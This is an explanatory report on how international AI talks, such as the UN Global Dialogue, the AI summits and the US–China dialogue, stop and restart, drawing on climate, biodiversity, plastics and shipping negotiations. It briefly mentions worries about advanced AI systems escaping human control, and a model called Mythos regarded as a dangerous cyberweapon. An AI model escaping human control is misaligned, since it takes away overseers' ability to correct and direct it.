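# Pausing and restarting international talks on AI

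## What is being paused, and where do governments discuss AI?

International talks on artificial intelligence (AI) are meetings at which governments discuss what the technology can do, the harm it might cause and the rules that could apply to it. They take place in a handful of forums, which here means any recurring setting for such talks, from a two-country dialogue to a United Nations (UN) body. Most of these forums are new. Expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, the AI summits began in 2023, and the UN's forum for all countries held its first full session in July 2026. Governments therefore have little experience of pausing and restarting such talks, and much of what people know about doing so comes from older negotiations on arms, climate and biology.

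The word "pause" has two meanings in this field. A pause in talks is a break in the meetings between governments. The United States and China held a first round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let them lapse. A development pause is an agreed halt or limit on building more capable AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. In September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), leading researchers and technology executives were again disagreeing in public about whether development should slow.

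Either kind of pause can happen without the other. American and Chinese companies kept building stronger models while their governments were not meeting, and laboratories could in principle agree to halt development without diplomats. But the two are connected, because several countries could hardly agree on a development pause, or on when to end it, without a working forum, and a government that suspects its rival of speeding up AI development during the talks has a reason to leave them.

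### How talks stop

Talks can stop in several ways, which differ mostly in what remains when the parties want to resume. The main things that may remain are the mandate (the decision that sets what a forum may discuss or negotiate, and until when), the draft text, the chair and the budget.

A suspension is a formal decision to stop a session and continue the same session later. It preserves more than any other kind of pause, because the mandate stays in force, the latest draft remains the working text, and the same chair resumes the work where delegates stopped. Its main weakness is that someone has to pay for extra days that the original budget did not cover.

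An adjournment closes the session, so the next meeting begins a new one. Diplomats use the term loosely, so it helps to read the decision itself. What carries over depends on what the parties agreed before the session closed. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN member states, closed its first session on 7 July 2026. Its mandate continued to a second session. The President of the General Assembly appointed successors to its two chairs on 16 October, according to the UN event page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. There was no draft text to hand over, and little budget. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and the support of existing organisations.

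A lapse occurs when meetings stop without anyone formally deciding to end them. The mandate may still exist because nobody revoked it, but the officials who knew the subject move to other posts, drafts go out of date, and no chair is responsible for scheduling the next meeting. Lapses are hard to date because outsiders notice them only after an expected meeting doesn't take place.

In a walkout, delegates leave the room in protest while their country remains a member. The mandate, text, chair and budget stay the same, and the delegation can return the next morning. Withdrawal is a formal exit from a forum or treaty. The remaining members keep their mandate, text and chair but lose the departing country's funding, and that country may have to apply to rejoin.

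Governments can also keep their distance without doing any of these things. The United States was absent when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. In February 2026 the American representative told the General Assembly that the Dialogue and its scientific panel were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Yet in July a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke at the Geneva session, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as working-level participation. A country in that position has nothing to rejoin,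 but it also hasn't accepted the forum's authority.

### A test for a return to substance

Reconvening is the return of the parties to a suspended or lapsed forum, or to a successor with the same task. It is the easy part to observe, because there is a date, a building and usually a photograph. A return to substance is harder to see. It means resumed work on text or commitments by delegates with authority to agree them, and it requires four things:

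1. The forum has a mandate to decide something, beyond exchanging views.
2. There is a text on the table, with wording that delegates can amend, accept or refuse.
3. The delegates have authority from their governments to agree to it.
4. Other parties can check whether a government is keeping its commitments.

Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep a commitment, serves the last point. It depends heavily on how specifically the commitment is drafted. Outsiders can check a promise to report serious AI incidents within thirty days, but there is very little they can check in a promise to promote trustworthy AI. On the third point, rank is a poor guide. A mid-level official with clear instructions may be able to settle a paragraph of text that afternoon, while a head of government who reads out a statement doesn't settle any.

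This test has no official standing, and a forum can meet part of it. In the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, for example, delegates had a text before their governments had agreed what kind of text it was. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's mandate up to 2026 as formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group's chair later told a preparatory committee, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

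### The main forums in December 2026

| Forum | Origin | Members | How it decides | Who can call the next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023 | Governments and companies that the host invites | No vote; each government chooses whether to sign the declaration | A government that offers to host |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Takes no decisions; its co-chairs write a summary | The General Assembly, which has ordered yearly sessions |
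| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The same resolution | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Members work out their own reports | The Panel runs its own work; the General Assembly decides whether it continues |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | A 2016 conference of the parties to a weapons treaty | The treaty's 128 parties | Consensus | The treaty's parties, at their meetings |
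| US–China dialogue | First round in Geneva, May 2024 | Two governments | Both must agree | Either can propose; both must accept |

The summits have the weakest formal basis, because no treaty or resolution obliges anyone to hold another. After Bletchley Park they moved to South Korea, France and India, and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). If no host came forward, the series would lapse without any government having to take the blame for ending it. Attending a summit also does not commit a government to the result. CSIS notes that the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration of 2025, while China signed it.

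The weapons group is much better established. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and it deals with systems that use sensor data to select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The treaty's parties set up the standing group after informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so a decision fails if any participant formally objects. The treaty has 128 parties, each able to block a new measure, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

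The parties can schedule the next session quickly, at least when nobody objects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that in 2025 they met for 31 minutes, skipped the general debate, and still scheduled two sessions of the group and a full review conference for the following year. The review conference, in November 2026, gave the group two more years to draw up an instrument. It did not decide whether that instrument would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

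The US–China dialogue has the fewest participants and the least formal structure. It had evidently resumed by the summer of 2026. A Romanian official told the UN session in Geneva that Romania welcomed the bilateral dialogue under way between leading AI powers, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The official named no countries but probably meant the United States and China.

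Other bodies also work on AI, including the G7 group of large democracies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a closed discussion that month noted that no Western country was among them and considered the agreement more display than commitment. Among the UN forums, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel may deal only with non-military AI, and the weapons group deals only with autonomous weapons, so none of them covers other military uses, such as AI that advises commanders.

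### The UN Global Dialogue and what Geneva produced

The Dialogue and the Panel originated in a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which recommended regular scientific assessments of AI and a policy forum to discuss them. In September 2024, member states took up these recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation over the details, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

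The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary.

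The consensus of 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. A single formal objection of that kind would have blocked a decision in the weapons group, but the General Assembly can decide by majority, so the objection only made support for the Panel look somewhat less united.

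The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue reports over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state and government and more than 60 ministers. One co-chair's closing speech gave higher figures of 4,200 people and nearly 170 states, but those were registrations. Organisers had collected 1,532 written submissions beforehand. In these, governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first, a split that matters for any later negotiation.

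The most solid product was probably the Panel's preliminary report, which its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented to the session. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The report also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, saying that this would politicise the evidence. That is a defensible choice for a scientific body, but it left the governments without a proposal to accept or reject.

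The Dialogue itself produced an 18-page summary, which its co-chairs released on 8 September. They saw emerging convergence on four points: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity; deep divides in infrastructure and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points would oblige a government to change a policy. The fourth also includes the need to look for agreement. Its fuller wording, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calls for identifying "areas of possible convergence".

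António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also presented a pledge on child safety and a network for sharing expertise on AI, and pressed for a global fund. An online hub gathered more than 350 voluntary commitments and initiatives from governments, companies and others.

The Dialogue in Geneva did not produce a negotiated text and was not meant to. The United Nations says it "is not a negotiating forum", a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. However, Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* observes that a summary nobody negotiated carries less political weight. In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij proposed that the first two sessions should produce a roadmap with six annexes for governments to negotiate, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models. None of the six is among the results that the UN lists from Geneva, and it is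 difficult to see how they could have been, given the mandate.

Views of the session differ. Several experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were optimistic, and more than one saw the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, is more critical, writing that the United States and China attended but were reluctant to commit themselves to anything collective. On the four-part test, the more critical view is closer to right. Geneva showed that 163 countries will attend such a session, but the delegates had no mandate to decide, no text and nothing they could have agreed to, so there were no commitments to check.

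The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which is the closest the resolution comes to calling for a negotiated text. It is less clear whether the Dialogue will continue after that. The UN describes it as a recurring yearly event, but Tanner and colleagues report a discussion whose participants understood it to have a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution gives some support to both readings. It requires yearly sessions with no end date, but it names places only for 2026 and 2027, and it says the General Assembly "may" decide on continuation at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If the Assembly takes no decision then, the Dialogue could lapse without a vote to end it.

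## How does an international forum formally stop and restart?

Governments stop a forum for roughly six reasons: deadlock, a lost quorum, protest, lack of money, a change of government, and deliberate delay. The reason affects what a restart requires. A forum that ran out of money needs new funding, while one that stopped over a real disagreement needs at least one government to change its position.

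Deadlock is probably the most common reason for a forum to stop. In November 2026 the UN's yearly climate conference, in Antalya, ran almost 48 hours past its deadline before its president conceded that countries did not agree on the main text, according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026). Overruns like that can also leave a conference without a quorum, the number of members who must be present to take a decision, because some delegates leave to catch flights. Protests tend to cause shorter breaks. At the climate conference in Baku in November 2024, small island states and the poorest countries walked out of a meeting on finance and came back, and the conference adopted a deal before the next morning.

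The expert group on autonomous weapons was due to hold its first session in August 2017, but it could not meet until November because several parties had not paid their dues. A change of government has a less predictable effect than a lack of money, since new officials may ask for time to review their predecessors' position or may drop it.

Deliberate delay is hard to prove because requests for more time look much the same whatever the motive. When countries met in February 2026 to elect a chair for the plastics treaty talks, Kuwait, Iran and Russia asked for more time to find a candidate everyone could accept. Millard (2026) reported in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* that other delegations accused them of stalling to use up the time.

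### Who may stop a meeting, and by what vote

The UN General Assembly created the UN's two civilian AI forums, and many other UN bodies follow similar rules to its own. Under the Assembly's rules, a session can last for months, while a meeting is a single sitting.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, any country's representative may move to suspend or adjourn a meeting during the discussion of any matter. The Assembly votes on the motion immediately, without debate. A motion to suspend the meeting takes precedence over every other proposal before the Assembly. Motions to adjourn the meeting, to adjourn the debate on the current item, and to close that debate come next, in that order.

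A motion to adjourn debate stops discussion of one item while the meeting continues. Besides the proposer, two representatives may speak for the motion and two against, and then the Assembly votes. Diplomats often use this motion to avoid a vote on a proposal they would rather not be seen rejecting.

A simple majority of the members "present and voting" decides these motions, and abstentions do not count. The President may open a meeting when a third of the members are present (65 of the current 193), but a majority of members (97) must be present for any decision. If 97 countries were present and 60 abstained, a vote of 19 to 18 would be enough to stop the meeting, with less than a tenth of the membership in favor.

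Stopping a whole session takes a separate decision. Rule 6 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* allows the Assembly to "adjourn temporarily" at any session and resume its meetings later. Although the rule says "adjourn", this is a suspension, because the same session continues. The Assembly has used the rule for very long pauses. It opened an emergency special session on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in April 1997 and has resumed it many times since, usually after authorising its President to do so when members ask.

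Treaty conferences write their own rules. In practice, the chair often announces a suspension and nobody objects. A formal vote, like the one that stopped the shipping talks in 2025, is less common. These rules cover only meetings, and a separate body of law governs how countries suspend or end a treaty.

### What a resumed session inherits

The plastics treaty talks show how much can carry over when a session resumes. Countries failed to finish a treaty at their fifth session, in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, and resumed that session in Geneva in August 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), delegates kept the agenda from Busan, the same chair, the same four working groups and the draft that the chair had issued on the last full day in Busan, but replaced two of the working groups' co-chairs. Countries still had not agreed on the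 rule that would allow a vote when consensus fails, so it stayed in brackets, which negotiators put around wording they have not accepted.

Adopted decisions are harder to reopen than drafts. Once the General Assembly has adopted or rejected a proposal, it can reconsider it at the same session only with a two-thirds majority. A suspension prolongs the session, so this rule continues to apply. The rule does not protect a draft that delegates have only discussed, or even approved in principle, and anyone may propose changes to it when the talks resume.

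Closing a session and starting another is different, although unfinished business may still carry over. At Antalya, the parties applied a draft rule that automatically places any unfinished item on the next ordinary session's agenda (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). The item returns under a new presidency, and delegates may have little agreed text to work from.

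Rule 6 does not specify who chooses the date and place of a resumed session, so the decision to suspend must either set them or leave the choice to someone. In treaty talks, this is usually the bureau, a small group of officers whom the parties elect, working with the secretariat. The bureau for the plastics talks, for example, met in October 2025 and called a one-day session for the following February. The Assembly meets at UN headquarters in New York by default. Any member country can request a special session without waiting for September, and if a majority agrees within 30 days, the Assembly must convene within 15 days of that agreement.

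Informal summits have no session that could stay open, no quorum, no elected bureau and usually no permanent secretariat, so almost everything depends on the next host. The host picks the date, the guests and the subject. Hosts of the AI summits have used this freedom to choose different themes, with Britain calling its 2023 meeting a "safety" summit, France choosing "action" in 2025 and India choosing "impact" in 2026. Each host could build on the previous summit's declaration or start from something else.

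### Four suspended negotiations

The four cases below all concern the environment, and in each of them delegates stopped with important work unfinished.

| Talks | Why they stopped | Gap | Text at the stop | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, The Hague, November 2000 | Deadlock, mainly over credit for forests | Nearly 8 months, to Bonn | Incomplete drafts and a compromise note from the president | Political agreement in July 2001, without the United States |
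| Biodiversity, Cali, November 2024 | Lost quorum, with finance unsettled | Nearly 4 months, to Rome | Advanced drafts on the remaining items | Agreement in February 2025 |
| Plastics, Busan, December 2024 | Deadlock over production, chemicals and finance | 8 months, to Geneva; then about 19 months to the next negotiating round | A chair's draft, entirely in brackets | No treaty; talks due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027 |
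| Shipping, London, October 2025 | A vote to delay, after US threats | Still adjourned after almost 14 months | A complete draft that a majority had approved | No adoption; talks now based on a weaker outline |

#### Climate: The Hague to Bonn

The conference in The Hague was meant to settle the detailed rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission limits for industrial countries. Delegates could not agree on how much of the carbon absorbed by its forests and farmland a country could count towards its target. The European Union wanted tight limits, while the United States, Japan, Canada and others wanted generous ones. Jan Pronk, the Dutch minister who presided, offered a compromise note, but it came late and the two sides still disagreed. On 25 November 2000 the parties suspended the session, intending to resume in May or June.

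In March 2001 the new American president, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol, which might have ended the process. But Pronk circulated new proposals, and the same session resumed in Bonn on 16 July with him presiding. A week later the other countries reached a political agreement. It gave Japan, Canada and others much of the forest credit that the European Union had resisted in The Hague, since the protocol could hardly come into force without them. Delegates needed another conference, in Marrakesh that autumn, to turn the deal into finished legal text.

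#### Biodiversity: Cali to Rome

The biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, stopped because it lost its quorum as delegates left during a final meeting that ran through the night into 2 November 2024. The biodiversity treaty requires two-thirds of its 196 parties, or 131, to be present for a decision, a larger share than the General Assembly requires. Countries had already adopted several important decisions, including one on a fund that would collect money from companies that use genetic data, and these remained valid. They had not agreed on how to pay for nature protection in poorer countries.

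The suspended session resumed in Rome on 25 February 2025 and ended three days later with an agreement. Susana Muhamad, Colombia's environment minister, had offered her resignation earlier that month but still presided. Countries adopted a plan for raising $200 billion a year by 2030 and a system for measuring progress. They put off the hardest question, whether to create a new permanent fund, by agreeing on a process that would lead to a decision in 2028. Delegates had run out of time in Cali because they disagreed about money, not only because they had flights to catch, but the disagreement was narrow enough that they could settle most of it in three days in Rome.

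#### Plastics: Busan to Geneva, and on to Nairobi

Countries left Busan with a plan to continue from the chair's draft, but they had not accepted its contents. Every line was in brackets, and the draft had no article on the treaty's scope, although one of the main disputes was whether the treaty could restrict plastic production at all. Heads of delegation met informally in Nairobi in the summer of 2025, and more than 2,600 delegates gathered in Geneva on 5 August.

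The text grew longer in Geneva. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations, reported that one co-chair compared it to a Christmas tree, with brackets even in article titles. With two days left, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, closed the working groups and issued his own new text. Many delegates thought it disregarded their work, and a revision on the last night did not win consensus either. He adjourned the session at 9:11 a.m. on 15 August without setting a date to resume.

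This second stop left the talks worse off than the first. In Busan, countries had at least agreed on which document to use next. In Geneva, South Korea wanted to continue from the chair's latest revision, Kuwait and its allies wanted to return to the Busan draft, India suggested the text from the working groups, and Cuba wanted every proposal to have equal standing. Vayas, the chair, resigned in October.

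The fifth session resumed again on 7 February 2026, for one day, to elect his successor. EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* notes that no substantive negotiations took place. After hours of fruitless talks, the 156 countries present voted, and Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, defeated candidates from Senegal and Pakistan. Some campaigners took this as proof that the talks had escaped the need for consensus, which seems premature because the countries voted only on who would chair the negotiations, not on the treaty itself.

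Cordano then planned a year of informal meetings and a single reference document to settle the dispute over texts. The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* (2026) reported in the spring that officials expected formal negotiations later in 2026. By the time the heads of delegation finished four days of informal talks in Bangkok on 30 September, the next formal round had been pushed back to March 2027, according to News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026).

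Cordano's document, which he calls an "aid to negotiations", contains options for the treaty's articles. One option would exclude plastic production, or only the level of production, from the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, and that environmental groups have accused Cordano of favouring the plastics industry. Cordano replies that the treaty has to be acceptable to everybody. Delegates were due to discuss the document in the second week of December, and nothing obliges them to adopt any part of it in Nairobi. The central dispute of Busan is still unresolved after two years, although countries may again have a common document to argue over.

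#### Shipping: an adjournment that has not ended

The environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approves a draft of rules of this kind and then adopts it at a later session. In April 2025 countries voted 63 to 16 to approve the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a falling limit on the greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. Countries were supposed to adopt the framework at an extraordinary session in October.

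Before that session, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships. If four countries had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 had supported the framework in April. Only 16 countries had been prepared to vote against the framework, but 57 voted to postpone it. The motion to delay let governments under pressure step back from the framework without rejecting it.

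Formally, this was the most orderly of the four stops. IMO (2025) announced that the session would reconvene in 12 months and that a working group would continue work on the technical guidelines the following week, which it did. By the spring of 2026 the arrangement was looser. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* gave 4 December as the date for resuming, subject to discussion at the committee's regular meeting earlier that week. The committee had also decided to let countries propose new changes to the approved draft.

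A working group met in September and late November but finished without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore led the drafting of a summary of the informal talks, but some governments objected even to formally recognizing it, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Researchers at University College London who followed the meeting found that most countries that spoke still supported the framework's basic design.

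A timetable change then prevented the restart. On the morning of 30 November, the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting to 4 December, the day it had kept free for the extraordinary session. The IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption only at the extraordinary session (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026), so delegates at the regular meeting could negotiate all week but could not adopt the framework.

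They approved the outline of a different package instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single set of emission targets would replace the framework's two tiers, then split into two at an unspecified later date, and the targets are open to negotiation again. Shipping companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly for a profit, instead of paying into a common fund as the framework would have required. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed that idea. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to start complying in 2030.

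The day before the meeting closed, Schuler wrote that the original framework "technically remains on the table" (*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). Its prospects are poor. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, said that negotiators would work from the new text in April 2027 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Another important meeting will follow in October 2027 (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

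Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided result would make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules need. His argument is serious because countries have to apply shipping rules in their own ports and fleets. Tom Pickerell, in the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), sees a greater danger in countries giving up agreed terms to reach consensus. The evidence so far favours Pickerell, because the framework's supporters gave up their timetable and some of its main provisions, but the United States and Saudi Arabia still opposed any mandatory charge. The new outline may still attract countries that the old draft could not, but nobody will know before the 2027 meetings.

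### What a fixed date and an agreed draft are worth

Of these four, only the shipping session had a definite return date when it stopped, and it is the only one that has not resumed. The delegates in The Hague had a rough target, which they missed, and those in Cali and Busan left the date for later. A date is still useful because it gives officials a reason to schedule preparatory work, as the IMO did in September and November. But it doesn't bind anyone who would rather not meet, particularly if the members must confirm it again beforehand.

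Finding a place to resume seems easier than one might expect. The three sessions that resumed did so in Bonn, Rome and Geneva, which all have UN offices and people who know how to run a large conference. None had to wait for a country to volunteer to host a full-scale summit.

How much a draft helps a restart depends on what the parties have agreed. In Busan, countries agreed to use a document but disagreed about nearly all of its contents. In Cali, they had a short list of unfinished items with fairly advanced wording, which is probably the best position to restart from. The shipping framework was more complete than the other drafts and a large majority had approved it, but its opponents used the year to reopen it. A finished draft saves time when the parties want an agreement, but it offers little protection when powerful members want a different agreement and the others are unwilling to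 outvote them.

Four cases support only limited conclusions. The two successes may have had easier disputes to resolve, in which case the procedure made little difference. In Bonn, the American withdrawal may have helped by making the other governments determined to save the protocol, but one case is not enough to separate that effect from the effects of Pronk's new proposals and the concessions on forests. All four processes had a secretariat, a mandate and years of earlier work, so they provide little evidence about informal dialogues that lapse. None involved military secrets or a race between two rivals. They are also well-known cases rather than a random sample, and two are unfinished. Arms control cases differ in some of these respects, and they include the 2001 biological weapons conference, which its parties suspended for a year.

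### Applying the procedure to AI

Suppose the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York in May 2027 and governments are close to agreeing on their "common understandings" when the second day ends. Suspending the session would preserve their draft. But the Dialogue is limited to two days and has no regular funding, so the General Assembly would probably have to authorise more time, and a donor would have to pay for it. A sensible decision to suspend would therefore specify the date, the document to continue from and the source of the money. The venue would already be settled, because the UN has its headquarters in New York.

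If the co-chairs could not get all that, they might do better to close the session and send the draft to the General Assembly, which may take up the Dialogue's future that autumn. A country that wanted the Dialogue to lapse could then move to adjourn the debate on that item instead of trying to defeat it. Under the Assembly's ordinary rules, this would take a simple majority of those voting. That looks unlikely after the lopsided vote on the scientific panel, but the shipping vote shows that an earlier majority may not hold. If a majority later regretted the lapse, any one country could request a special session on AI, and with the majority's agreement the Assembly could meet about six weeks after the request.

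An AI summit would have far fewer procedures for resuming talks. If governments in Geneva failed to agree on a declaration in June 2027, they would have no session to suspend and no officers with a duty to call them back. Switzerland could invite them to return in the autumn, but they could decline. Before everyone left, it could make resuming easier by getting the next host to announce a date, publishing the draft with the disputed passages marked, and asking a few governments to keep working on those passages. The next host could still set the draft aside and invite a different group of countries.

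## Why did US-China talks on AI lapse after 2024, and what restarted them?

The dialogue between the United States and China on AI had even less formal structure than an AI summit. It had no secretariat or draft text, only an agreement between the two presidents that their officials should talk. It lapsed after one round in May 2024. The next official exchange came in September 2026, under a different American president and with different ministries in charge.

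### One round in Geneva

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to start the talks. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's account of the Geneva meeting six months later comes from four people who attended it.

The Americans arrived with a large delegation and high hopes, wanting to discuss advanced systems that might escape human control. The Chinese delegation treated this concern as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was proposing restraint in AI while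 cutting off the chips China needed to catch up. In its own statement after the meeting, China confirmed that its delegation had protested against the American restrictions.

Some American observers also objected to Beijing's choice of delegation. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. To the critics, this suggested that Beijing saw the meeting as more about relations with Washington than about AI. They may be right, but the choice of leader is weak evidence, because officials from China's technology ministries also attended and a foreign ministry is an ordinary choice to lead a first meeting between governments.

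The two countries reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Peru in November 2024, he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The statement was narrow and left both militaries free to use AI in early-warning systems, for example. Neither government could check the other's compliance. The statement came from the leaders' meeting, not from a second round of the dialogue.

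### The lapse

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. He is not a neutral source, since he was defending his own policy, but later events fit his account. The new administration held no second round in 2025, and Donald Trump and Xi did not revive the AI talks when they agreed a trade truce in Busan that October.

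The change of government only partly explains the lapse. Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold another round and did not. Neither side had much reason to hurry, because the first round had shown that China would raise the subject of chips and the United States would not discuss it. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers, who saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

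### Mythos and the Beijing summit

An AI model called Mythos seems to have changed the American position. Anthropic, an American AI company, revealed it in the spring of 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. People in government and industry regarded the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the form of the channel was still undecided.

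In Beijing on 14 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he expected a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. This subject suited the two governments better than the Geneva subject of runaway AI, which Chinese officials had found abstract, because a criminal gang with a hacking tool threatens Chinese banks as much as American ones.

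Bessent also said that the United States could have these discussions because it was ahead, a remark Beijing probably welcomed less. Daniel Remler, an American diplomat who took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". So the model may have made people in China worry both about its misuse and about falling behind.

Progress was slow over the summer. On 24 July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Eastmoney's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). At the UN session that month, Romania welcomed the bilateral dialogue, by which it probably meant this agreement to talk. The first formal exchange that either government reported came two months later.

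### AI joins the trade talks

That exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations between Bessent and China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI that would look for common goals and threats, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of incidents that affected national security. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussions.

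Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The ministry named He and Bessent as the leads, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The AI talks had thus moved from diplomats and security officials to the officials in charge of tariffs, who met regularly and had other business that both governments wanted to finish.

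On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described much the same outcome, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments use different names for the dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese statement still said "AI".

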